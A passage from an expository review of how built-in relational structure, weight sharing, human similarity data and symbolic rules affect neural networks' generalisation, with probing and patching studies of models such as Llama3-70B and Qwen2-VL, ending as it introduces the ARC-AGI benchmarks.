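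The links do not ensure that training finds the right messages. The network that computes them sees everything about both objects, so it could learn, for example, that red blocks are heavy. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) make this criticism of the Relation Network in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*. The Relation Network feeds each pair of objects to a generic network, which can fit the training data by using details of particular objects and then generalise unreliably to new ones. Knowing the relations was also not enough in Ejaz and Bareinboim's traffic simulations, where the large gains came only when the designers also supplied a causal diagram.

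### Keeping only the comparisons

Webb and colleagues favour a stricter design, which they call a relational bottleneck. It passes the relations between objects, but nothing about the objects themselves, to the part of the network that makes the decision. If the relations are enough to determine the answer, the bottleneck leaves the network fewer representations to search through without removing anything it needs.

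CoRelNet, which Kerg and colleagues (2022) introduced in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, is a very simple example. An encoder turns each object into a vector *z*<sub>i</sub>. The network computes the dot product *z*<sub>i</sub> · *z*<sub>j</sub> for every pair, rescales each row of the resulting table to add up to 1, and gives the table to an ordinary feedforward network.

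Suppose that the vectors for different objects have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Before rescaling, a dog, a cat and the same dog again give a table with rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). A plane, a car and the same plane give the same table. A dog followed by two identical cats gives (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1). A network that has learned to tell these two tables apart can recognise the pattern ABA in objects it has never encountered.

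Kerg and colleagues trained several architectures on images of simple shapes and tested them on shapes that were not in the training data. These are the average accuracies over ten runs for two of the architectures:

| Task | CoRelNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Are two objects the same? | 94.7% | 96.3% |
| Does the top object occur in the bottom row? | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Does it occur there, with the other two bottom objects different? | 92.2% | 75.1% |
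| Do two rows follow the same pattern, such as AAB? | 97.7% | 50.3% |
| Do two objects match in colour, in shape, in both or in neither? | 47.2% | 89.1% |

The bottleneck made little difference to simple comparisons. It helped most when the network had to compare patterns of sameness, where the transformer did no better than chance. It hurt performance on the last task because CoRelNet has one similarity score for each pair of objects, and that score can't show whether the colour or the shape matched.

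Further experiments by Kerg and colleagues showed where the gain came from. Performance on new shapes fell when they also passed the object vectors to the decision network. Leaving the encoder untrained, with random weights, did not reduce performance on the basic tasks, because identical objects still get identical vectors. They also tried a more flexible comparison, (*W*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>i</sub>) · (*W*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>j</sub>), with *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> learned in training. If both matrices leave vectors unchanged, this is the original dot product, so the flexible version could have done everything the original did. But training did not find that solution, and the flexible version generalised worse.

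CoRelNet has weaknesses that would show up on real images. When Kerg and colleagues gave each shape an irrelevant background colour, even a trained encoder often failed to ignore the colour without a strong penalty on its activations. CoRelNet could apply what it had learned to unseen patterns of four objects, but not if the training data omitted both ABAA and ABAB. Omitting only one of them did not hurt its performance. As with combinations of attributes, the model still needed training data that covered the possibilities, despite its built-in structure.

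The clearest evidence on data efficiency concerns an earlier model, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, which Webb co-developed. It stores what it sees in one set of vectors and the roles that objects play in another, and it uses the first set only to look up entries in the second. According to the review by Webb and colleagues, it can learn relational patterns from as few as four examples, while networks with a similar memory but no such separation need roughly ten times as much data. In one experiment with 100 possible objects, most ordinary architectures did well when the training data included all of them. When the experimenters withheld 95, only the model with this separation generalised well.

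Newer versions, such as the Abstractor, are less strict. A transformer's attention mechanism normally computes how relevant each input is to every other input, then mixes their contents accordingly. The Abstractor also computes relevance from the inputs, but it mixes learned vectors that contain no information about them. It transforms the two inputs in a pair differently before comparing them, so it can represent relations such as "greater than", where order matters. A plain dot product gives the same result in either order. In a sorting task, the Abstractor learned substantially faster than a transformer.

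Building in a comparison can also help a network handle values outside the range of its training data. *Extrapolatable Relational Reasoning with Comparators in Low-Dimensional Manifolds*, an anonymous submission from 2020, describes a module that reduces each object to a few numbers and subtracts one object's numbers from another's, much as the learners in transitive inference subtract ranks. Networks with the module learned to compare the sizes of shapes and then judged shapes larger than any in training with 94% accuracy, against 80% for a plain network. On matrix puzzles from a popular kind of IQ test, with colours and sizes outside the training range, networks with the module scored 25.9%, against 18.9% for the best of four rivals and 12.5% for guessing among the eight options. These networks therefore did well on a task that was mostly comparison, but still did poorly on one that also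 required finding the rule.

### Sharing weights across a symmetry

Marcus's network could not copy the last digit of a binary number because that digit had never varied in training. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, tested whether using the same weights for every digit position would fix this. They trained two networks on the 16 even numbers that can be written with five binary digits, then tested them on the 16 odd ones. On average over 100 runs, the ordinary network copied 12% of the odd numbers correctly and the one with shared weights copied 100%.

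Weight sharing implements a symmetry, which is a change to the input that leaves the task essentially the same. For example, moving a digit to another position does not change how to copy it. In the second experiment, the change was replacing one syllable with another. The network had to tell patterns such as "ga ti ga" (ABA) from "ga ti ti" (ABB), then do the same with syllables not seen in training.

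Mitchell and Bowers gave each syllable three inputs, one for each position in the sequence. In "wo fe wo", the inputs are (1, 0, 1) for "wo" and (0, 1, 0) for "fe". The network applies the same two detectors to every syllable, so the syllables share weights, and it keeps each detector's highest score. If the detectors have the weights (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the first scores 2 on "wo" and 0 on "fe", while the second scores 1 on both. The highest scores are 2 and 1, so the network classifies the sequence as ABA. For "wo fe fe", the highest scores are 1 and 2, so it classifies that sequence as ABB. No weight is tied to a particular syllable, so the network can handle syllables it wasn't trained on. The network with shared weights got every test sequence right, whereas the one without them got 45%, which is close to chance.

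The ordinary network could have represented the same solutions, because sharing weights only restricts the functions a network can represent. Sharing improved generalisation by ruling out solutions that fit the training data but fail on new inputs. It would have done harm if the right answer had been among the solutions it ruled out. For example, no setting of the shared weights could have followed the rule "copy the first four digits and finish with 0". The gain also depended on the designers choosing the right symmetry for each task, because the arrangement that worked for digits doesn't apply to syllables. Both test sets were also tiny, with only four sequences in the syllable test.

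### Separating attributes and objects

Disentanglement methods are meant to learn attribute structure without attribute labels. Many use variational autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder reconstructs the image from that list. Ideally, each number would represent one attribute.

Tonnaer, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with LSBD Representations*, reports that Montero and colleagues (2021) and Schott and colleagues (2022) found that the methods of the time did not generalise to new combinations as promised. One likely reason is that these methods learn to model the distribution of the training data. If most large objects in the data are red, a method can model them well with a single number for "large and red".

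Tonnaer tested a more structured version, in which a change such as a rotation acts on one part of the representation as a fixed linear transformation, and found no obvious improvement. Both this model and the traditional ones performed poorly in the harder tests, although the encoder sometimes placed new combinations sensibly even when the model as a whole assigned them very low likelihood. Lippl and Stachenfeld found with transitive equivalence that even a network that separates attributes may fail on new combinations.

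Training on comparisons may be a better way to get networks to represent attributes separately. Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, trained networks to judge how similar two shapes were in size and brightness. One network had to compute its answer as the distance between the two shapes' vectors, and the other passed both vectors to a generic network. The first learned faster and generalised sooner to sizes and brightnesses outside the training range. It also represented size and brightness in directions at right angles, as Uselis and colleagues' theorem requires. Both networks were trained on answers computed from the true sizes and brightnesses, which contained much of this structure, but only the network with the built-in distance picked it up.

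Object-centred networks give each object its own set of numbers, called a slot. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) asked whether such networks should learn to draw images from slots (the generative approach) or only to read slots from images (the non-generative approach). They concluded that generation is not required, but argued that it makes new combinations much easier to handle.

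Imagine images with only two pixels. A penguin in snow has the pixel values (5, 7), a camel in snow (7, 19) and a penguin in the desert (7, 9). If a decoder draws each image by adding a part for the animal to a part for the background, the camel in the desert must be

(7, 19) + (7, 9) − (5, 7) = (9, 21).

This is the same arithmetic that gave the vector for the red triangle, applied to pixels. To interpret an unfamiliar image, the system can adjust its slots step by step until the image it generates matches the input. Brady and colleagues call this search. The system can also generate new combinations in advance and train its encoder on them, which they call replay.

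Designers can require the decoder to build an image by adding together the parts produced from each slot, either through its architecture or by penalising interactions between slots. The same approach works for some more complicated interactions between objects and backgrounds. Brady and colleagues prove that the encoder has no equally simple form when images have many more pixels than underlying attributes. The constraint on the encoder depends on the geometry of the set of all possible images, including those missing from the training data, so a designer can't write it down in advance.

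Brady and colleagues tested this with realistic computer-generated images of animals. The networks they trained from scratch got at least 99.8% of familiar combinations right. On unseen pairs of animal and background, networks trained with labels got almost nothing right, and those trained by redrawing images got 7.9%. Scores were 53% to 65% on unseen pairs of animal and texture, and 96% to 99.9% on unseen pairs of animals that never overlapped in the image. Ordinary encoders therefore generalised well when the objects did not interact.

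The networks trained to reconstruct images already had a suitable decoder, but it did not help their encoders with unseen backgrounds. Scores rose significantly when Brady and colleagues used the decoder for replay, and again when they added search. On unseen textures, search alone gave a clear improvement. Pretraining the encoder on large image collections also improved results without using the decoder, and larger collections generally helped more. The experiments therefore show a gain in data efficiency, but they do not show that encoders can't generalise.

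### Borrowing human similarity judgements

Structure can also come from people's judgements of what is alike. Vision models tend to capture similarities between closely related things, such as breeds of dog, but not broader ones, such as those between dogs and other animals like fish. In an example from Lampinen and Greff's *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (2025), most people pick the starfish as the odd one out of a fox, a cat and a starfish, whereas most vision models pick the cat because they rely on background colour and texture.

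Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, added the missing structure in three steps:

1. They took a large pretrained model and learned a linear adjustment of its representations that made it match people's choices in an odd-one-out task. Its agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%, close to the 67% that inconsistency among people allows.
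2. They used this "teacher" to judge ten million sets of three images, mostly because the human dataset covers too few images to retrain a large model without overfitting.
3. They trained "student" models to reproduce the teacher's judgements, while a penalty kept the students' weights close to their original values.

In the third step, the student learns to copy how similar the teacher rates each pair, as well as which pair it chooses. If the teacher gives fox and cat a similarity of 2 and each of the other two pairs a similarity of 1, converting these scores to probabilities gives 58%, 21% and 21%. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards these. In the finished students, images of animals are closer together and further from images of food and furniture, although the students have no explicit hierarchy of categories.

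For the broadest comparisons, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements from 473 people. The student models agreed with the majority choice 35–57% of the time before the training and 66–69% afterwards. Part of the gain came from copying a strong model, whatever its structure. One student rose from 36% to 56% with a teacher that had no human adjustment, and to 68% with one that did. Another fell from 57% to 49% with the unadjusted teacher but rose to 69% with the adjusted one.

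The students also generalised better. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether models could recognise a category from a single labelled image, and performance improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also improved in every test where training and test images came from different subgroups of a category. On a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These tests mainly compare the students with the same models before this training, so they don't separate the effect of the human judgements from the effect of copying a stronger model.

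This method adds associative but not relational structure. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores higher-order relations and how context changes people's judgements. They also point out that human judgements contain mistakes and may differ between cultures, so matching them perfectly may not be desirable.

### Explicit rules

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit rules or a program that reasons over symbols. A simple one might use a network to read handwritten digits and an ordinary program to add them. The network doesn't have to learn addition, so the system should be able to add longer numbers than those in its training data.

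Marra, Genevès and colleagues give examples of success in such settings in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026). Systems of this type have generalised from short numbers to longer ones in addition, and from fewer disks to more in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Neural Logic Machines, which compute over objects and relations, generalised from small problems to larger ones in sorting and in reasoning about graphs. But Marra and colleagues present the broader claim that these systems generalise better out of distribution as a hypothesis, and say researchers still have to find out when it holds.

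One reason for caution is what they call a reasoning shortcut. Suppose a network is trained only on the rule that the digits in the first two of three images must add up to the digit in the third. It can always satisfy the rule by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. In another of their examples, a driving system must stop for red lights and for pedestrians, and it learns to represent pedestrians as red lights. This works until the system controls an ambulance, which is allowed to go through red lights, so it could hit pedestrians. The rules are correct, but the system fails because its symbols don't mean what the designers intended.

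Another problem is that exact reasoning with probabilities can become intractable as the number of symbols grows. Approximations help but may lose accuracy or guarantees. Marra and colleagues reject the blanket claim that such systems can't scale. They also note that the makers of leading language models already use solvers and proof checkers, both as tools for the finished model and as a source of training signals. That gives general models access to explicit rules without building the rules into their architecture.

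### The objection from scale

Many engineers doubt that built-in structure is worth the trouble, because a general architecture with more data often catches up. In computer vision, for example, convolutional networks, which use the same weights everywhere in an image, were once standard. But according to Muttenthaler and colleagues, every large vision model in practical use now has a Vision Transformer at its core. Two other findings also support this doubt. Brady and colleagues found that large-scale pretraining made up for much of what their encoders lacked, and Redhardt and colleagues found that plain networks learned to combine modules once they had enough training tasks. Even Webb and colleagues, who favour the bottleneck, accept that large language models can solve some analogy problems as well as college students.

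However, general architectures have structure too. A transformer uses the same weights for every position in its input, which is the kind of sharing that Mitchell and Bowers had to add to their network. It also compares every pair of inputs by a dot product, as CoRelNet does, and differs mainly by mixing the comparisons with the contents of the inputs. It passes information between inputs much like a graph network in which every object is linked to every other. The success of transformers is therefore evidence that a little very general structure is enough when data are plentiful, but not that structure is unnecessary.

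More data hasn't removed every gap either. The models that Muttenthaler and colleagues improved had already been pretrained, some on enormous collections of images. On the broad similarity judgements, two of Google's general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models had before their extra training, but substantially worse than those models did after it. This is the best evidence here that adding structure can improve on scale alone, though stronger models have appeared since and may have closed the gap. It isn't evidence for special architectures, because the structure came from extra training.

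The evidence that architecture improves final ability is weaker. The transformer that scored at chance on the row-matching task had trained from scratch on a small set of shapes, and that score doesn't show how it would do after training on thousands of different shapes. In the experiment with 100 objects, most ordinary architectures caught up once the training data included every object.

A plain network can catch up in this way only if someone can collect the missing data, which is unrealistic when there are many attributes to combine. A network that needs far fewer combinations may then be the only one that works. But its designers must know which structure fits the task, and CoRelNet's failure with colours and shapes shows how badly a network can perform when they choose the wrong one.

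## Looking inside trained models

Test scores alone can't show whether a plain network has learned relational structure, so researchers look for it in the network's activations. They also want to know whether the network's answers on unfamiliar inputs depend on that structure, which is harder to establish.

### Reading activations and changing them

Decoding a feature means reading it from the activations with a linear probe. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Suppose two entries in a representation are both 1 when the cat is on top of the person and 0 when the person is on top of the cat, and later layers read only the first entry. A probe that reads the second entry will be right every time, but changing that entry would not change the network's answers.

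To find out what a network uses, researchers intervene on it by changing its activations and observing the output. They can patch a component, replacing its activations with those it produced for a different input, or ablate it, removing its contribution. In the example, patching the first entry reverses the answer, while patching the second has no effect. The additive structure in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO and the readable task descriptions in Redhardt and colleagues' networks were both found by decoding, so they don't by themselves show that the networks rely on what the probes found.

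### How a language model follows a rule

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used both methods on Llama3-70B, an open language model from Meta. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and an unfinished third. After "moss lamp moss" and "fern coin fern", for instance, the model should complete "desk bell" with "desk", because the pattern is ABA. If the examples follow ABB, it should answer "bell". Infants learned these same patterns in Marcus's experiments. The words were random, so associations between them did not help. The model got 95% of the prompts right.

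Yang and colleagues found that three kinds of attention head, the separate units in which a transformer carries out attention, do the task in sequence:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, act at the last word of each complete example. They attend to the earlier word that matches it, which is the first word in ABA and the second in ABB. They pass on mainly the position of that word and not its identity, so their output amounts to "same as the first word", whatever the word is.
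2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last word of each complete example, where the model has recorded its role, and predict the role of the missing word.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that has this role in the unfinished example and copy it to the output.

To find the heads that carry roles, Yang and colleagues patched activations between pairs of prompts. One prompt might follow the pattern ABA, with "moss lamp moss" and then "desk bell", while the other follows ABB, with "lamp moss moss" and then "bell desk". The right answer to both is "desk". If a head carries the rule, patching its output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should make the model apply ABB to "desk bell" and answer "bell". That answer is wrong for both prompts, so the head can't produce it by carrying over the other prompt's answer.

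The effect of each patch was how far it moved the model's preference. If the model scored "desk" 12 and "bell" 9 before the patch, and "desk" 9 and "bell" 11 after it, its preference for "bell" over "desk" would have risen from 9 − 12 = −3 to 11 − 9 = 2, an effect of 5.

Yang and colleagues then ablated the heads, starting with those that had the largest effects. For all three kinds, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the heads with the smallest effects from the same layers, it reached zero only after they had removed almost every head. Llama3-70B therefore depends on these heads for this task, although the ablations used only 20 prompts and two simple rules.

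The roles were not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others. The result fits Smolensky's view that a symbolic description of a network is only approximate.

### What makes the mechanism appear

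Llama3-70B learned its mechanism from ordinary text, but its transformer architecture might have made that easy. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of task to separate the effects of architecture and data.

They measured the mechanism by a "flip rate". At the last word of the example, they subtracted the network's average activations for ABA examples and added those for ABB examples, or the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gave the answer that the other rule requires. It depended strongly on how varied the training data were:

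| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 words, 2 rules | 0% |
| 100 words, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 words, 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 or more words, 2 rules | close to 100% |

Li and Webb took these measurements when a network first reached 95% accuracy. The networks with 100 words and two rules could already handle new prompts, so they had found some other solution that generalised. Their flip rate eventually rose sharply with further training.

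In another experiment, some words only ever appeared as A and others only as B. When every word was restricted in this way, a network could take a shortcut by learning each word's type and choosing the query word whose type matched that of the example's last word. All the networks did well on ordinary test prompts, but the flip rate fell from 98% when no words were restricted to nearly zero when all were. Li and Webb then reversed the types, so that the shortcut gave wrong answers. Networks trained on 100 words, all restricted, failed this test. Networks with larger vocabularies passed however many words were restricted, perhaps because learning a type for each of thousands of words is harder than comparing words.

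Architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed three features of the transformer that might encourage symbolic processing, one at a time, and the flip rate was still 100% in two cases and about 90% in the third. Even plain feedforward networks showed the same signs of the mechanism. This is strong evidence against the strictest reading of "needed", that designers must build in relational structure. The networks could apply a practised rule to new words, but the experiment did not test whether they could learn new rules.

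### Binding by position in images

Assouel and colleagues studied Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. They showed it several coloured shapes with a caption describing all but one, and the model had to describe the remaining shape. The model first matches the caption to the image and retrieves the positions of the described objects. Position ID heads, mostly in layers 18 to 21, then compute the position of the remaining object. Feature retrieval heads, in layers 21 to 27, use this position to look up the object's colour and shape.

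An attention head finds an image patch using a vector called the patch's key. Assouel and colleagues averaged the difference between the keys at two positions over many images, then used this average to swap the position codes of two objects in a new image. When they did this in the layers that contain the feature retrieval heads, the model gave the other object's colour 93–99% of the time. The same average worked whatever the objects were, so the position code must be largely independent of the object at that position. Position therefore serves the same function as roles in Smolensky's scheme.

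Binding fails more often when objects share features. The table gives the model's accuracy at describing the missing object in two sizes of grid:

| Grid | Few shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The position codes were weaker in scenes with many shared features. To test whether this caused the errors, Assouel and colleagues replaced the model's code for the missing object's position with the average code for that position in scenes with fewer shared features. This recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so weak position codes cause many of the errors, but not all.

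The study did not establish why the codes become weaker. One plausible reason is that the model has to find the objects in the caption by their features. In the 4 × 4 grid with many shared features, each of four colours appears four times, so "red" alone matches four objects. The repair also does not address crowding itself, since accuracy in the larger grid was only 79% even when the objects shared fewer features.

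*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the position signal comes mainly from the vision encoder, which processes the image before the language model receives it, and secondarily from the language model itself. It also reports that amplifying the signal corrects binding failures in natural images. Models may therefore fail on crowded scenes because a mechanism they already have is too weak, not because they lack one.

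### Rules as clouds of points

In *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) studied how a network's representations determine whether it can apply a rule that was missing from its training. They used a simplified version of the matrix puzzles in IQ tests. A row of three pictures follows a rule, such as "all have the same shape", and the solver chooses which of two other rows follows the same rule. Each of the 40 rules applies a relation to an attribute. The networks trained on 35 of them, so a network might have been trained on "constant number" and "OR shape" but never "constant shape".

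Each row gets a vector, and the network's answer is the choice whose vector is closer to that of the example row. The vectors of all rows that follow one rule form a cloud. Shang and colleagues predict the error for a pair of rules from a signal-to-noise ratio whose leading terms are

(signal + size difference) / √(1/*D* + overlap).

The signal is the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds, relative to the size of the correct rule's cloud. The size difference is positive if the other cloud is larger. *D* is roughly the number of directions in which the correct rule's cloud spreads out, and a larger *D* helps because random differences along many directions tend to cancel. The overlap measures how much the clouds spread along the line between their centres. A ratio of 0 means a 50% error rate, which is chance. A ratio of 1 means 16%, and a ratio of 2 means about 2%.

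The predictions closely matched the errors of all four networks. The distances between vectors determine the answers by definition, so the notable result is that a few summary numbers are enough to predict the errors. Most of the differences between types of rule came from the signal. In all four networks, the signal tended to grow as *D* shrank, because training squeezed even the unseen rules into the directions that separated the 35 familiar ones.

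Shang and colleagues also trained the best network to maximise the ratio directly. Its representations then had a higher *D* and less overlap, but its error on unseen rules was 16.2%, not significantly different from its error after ordinary training. Improving these features of the geometry was therefore not enough to improve generalisation.

The best network, the Scattering Compositional Learner, has a built-in advantage because it applies one shared relational module to every attribute. Its results were also the closest to people's. On the same puzzles, 25 people got 27.0% wrong and the network 26.8%. The pairs of rules that were harder for the network also tended to be harder for people (a rank correlation of 0.62) and took them longer (0.90). This does not show that people use the same representations, because Shang and colleagues made no brain recordings. They predict that signal rises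 and *D* falls from early visual areas to later ones. People also got no training on these rules, though they had probably met similar ones in daily life.

### One picture, two networks

The studies described so far found orderly structure in networks that generalise. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, show that good performance doesn't guarantee such order. Each of their networks produces a single image by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Plotting a unit's activation at every pixel also gives an image, so one can see what every unit in the network computes.

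Kumar and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture that draw the same nearly symmetrical skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent, starting from random weights. The two pictures look identical, but the networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves become symmetrical only at the output, after many layers of irregular patterns.

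The two networks also respond differently to changes in a single weight. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink, whereas changing a weight in the trained network distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it encodes one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesise that large models have the same flaw and that it harms generalisation where training data are sparse.

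Kumar and colleagues' example from language models is GPT-3, released in 2020. Asked three times for each total, it always added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly, but always gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. A model with one procedure for adding should get the same total whatever the objects are. The result suggests that GPT-3 lacked such a procedure, but newer models make fewer of these mistakes, and Kumar and colleagues point out that a fractured model could still answer every question correctly if its training covered enough cases.

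The skull experiment shows that networks can behave identically yet have very different representations, and the effects of changing their weights suggest that the orderly representation would be easier to adapt. The experiment doesn't test generalisation, because the training data included every pixel. The evolved network was also unusual because people had guided its development by choosing pictures over many generations.

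Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence about generalisation in *Are UFOs Real?*. They trained one network alongside a second that learned to compress and reconstruct the first one's activations, and they rewarded the first for activations that were easy to compress. Regular patterns compress well, so this encourages order. They tried it on division modulo 97, where 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. Small transformers usually memorise the training problems early and solve unseen ones only much later, a delay known as grokking.

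With the reward, the typical transformer learned to solve unseen problems in about a twelfth as many training steps. This supports the view that orderly representations help, and the evidence comes from an intervention on training, not just a correlation. Ordinary transformers also learned to solve unseen problems, so order reduced the amount of training needed. The experiment doesn't show that they could have generalised without eventually acquiring order.

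### Orbits without gravity

A network may also learn a representation that suits only its training task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> (the share of variation the predictions account for) above 0.9999.

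Vafa and colleagues then asked whether the network had an inductive bias towards Newton's laws. If it represented the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, a little further training should have been enough for it to predict quantities that depend on them. They trained it on 1% of the true gravitational forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to find the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered the correct law.

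Networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello nearly always predicted legal ones. But when Vafa and colleagues then trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the true one. It had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, which was all its original training required. Across several architectures, networks whose inductive bias was closer to the true state of the board also did better on new tasks that depended on that state.

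In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with planets to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues' transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random initial vector, so neighbouring positions started out no more alike than distant ones. Even after the transformer had trained on 20 billion tokens, a linear probe could recover the coordinates with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of only 0.86. A network that represents positions only roughly can't accurately calculate the distances that gravity depends on.

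Liu and colleagues gave transformers the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise to the past positions during training, which stopped small errors from building up. The network still did not learn gravity when it received 100 past positions. Probes recovered the shape of the orbit almost perfectly (*R*<sup>2</sup> about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The network seemed to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, and continue the curve. When Liu and colleagues restricted it to the two most recent positions, the probes recovered the force with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.999 and the shape of the orbit less well.

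The reason is that two positions are too few to determine an ellipse but enough for Newton's method. If **r**(*t*) is the position at time *t*, Δ a short interval and **a** the acceleration due to gravity, then

**r**(*t* + Δ) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ) + **a**Δ<sup>2</sup>.

Suppose a planet's horizontal coordinate goes from 0.98 to 1.00 in an interval of 0.2, and its horizontal acceleration is −0.5. Without gravity, the next value would be 1.02. Gravity subtracts 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, so the next value is 1.00. A network that receives only two positions has to work out the acceleration to predict the third.

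A transformer can learn a representation of force, but people who knew the physics imposed the restriction that produced it. The networks with long contexts predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who judged the networks by their predictions would have chosen ones that did not represent gravity. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian networks to generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they describe this as speculation.

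### Compressed representations

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a simpler kind of structure, a small set of variables that describes the state of a system. They simulated systems that move in three dimensions, such as the chaotic Lorenz system, and used a random rotation with added noise to turn the three coordinates into ten numbers. A network with 500 fixed recurrent units had to predict the next ten numbers. They trained it on three systems and tested it on new rotations of those systems and on three new ones.

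The network passed both tests only when it had a narrow layer, or bottleneck, between its recurrent units and its output, though it learned its training data without one. It did best with a bottleneck of ten units, the same number as the input, although the bottleneck's activity was still close to three-dimensional. The three main directions of this activity matched the hidden variables of the simulated systems, including the unfamiliar ones.

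Rajpal and Goodman also measured "causal emergence", which is how much better these three directions (*V*) predict their own future than the recurrent units (*Y*<sup>i</sup>) do one at a time:

Ψ = *I*(*V*<sub>t</sub>; *V*<sub>t+1</sub>) − Σ *I*(*Y*<sup>i</sup><sub>t</sub>; *V*<sub>t+1</sub>),

where *I* is the information that one quantity carries about another. During training, Ψ fell and then rose, while the prediction error only fell. Networks with more predictive and more widely distributed representations generalised better. Recordings from eight rats learning to alternate between the arms of a maze showed a similar fall and rise in the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, but the rats had no unfamiliar maze to generalise to.

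The experiment shows only that this network needed a bottleneck. Rajpal and Goodman cite earlier work in which networks generalised without compressing their inputs, and say it is unclear whether emergence is necessary. A compact description of a system's state also isn't relational structure in the full sense, because it doesn't record which item fills which role.

### What probing cannot settle

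A probe can detect only the features its designer thought to test for. Liu and colleagues, who acknowledge this limit, tested for forces and ellipses because they already knew the physics. Results can also depend on how researchers describe a feature. Vafa and colleagues note that probes of Othello networks gave different results when the board was described in terms of black and white than when it was described relative to the player whose turn it was. A probe may therefore fail even when the network encodes the same facts in a different form, perhaps one that no weighted sum can extract.

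A successful probe can mislead too. In the networks with long contexts, probes recovered force with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of about 0.9. Someone who had not also tested for ellipses might have taken this as evidence that the networks used Newton's laws. When probes can recover several descriptions from the same activations, they can't show which one the network uses.

Interventions can show which components a network needs for a task, but only for one network at a time. Llama3-70B applies the ABA rule with symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads. Li and Webb's small transformers also had symbol abstraction heads, but they then kept the two query words in separate parts of a vector and rotated it for one rule but not the other, so that the right word ended up in the part that the output layer reads. Ablating retrieval heads shows that Llama3-70B can't do the task without them, but the small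 transformers do it with no such heads.

Ablation, like damage to the hippocampus, is too blunt to isolate generalisation. If a model depends on certain heads for every prompt, removing them will impair its answers to familiar and unfamiliar prompts alike.

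## How frontier systems handle unfamiliar puzzles

Researchers can study a network's inner workings most easily on small tasks with known rules, such as completing an ABA pattern. The fullest record of how leading AI systems handle unfamiliar rules comes from the ARC-AGI benchmarks, devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of coloured-grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of small video games without instructions. The Foundation also holds an annual competition.

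### A grid puzzle and a game

A grid puzzle gives the solver a few pairs of input and output grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input. In an invented example, every input contains several shapes and one coloured cell in the corner, and in every output the largest shape has taken the colour of that cell. "Largest" is a relation, so a solver that only remembers the shapes and colours in the examples will fail when the new input has different ones. Real puzzles, such as those in ARC-AGI-2, have harder rules. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a study in which two to ten people attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task, and concludes that people can solve all of them without training.

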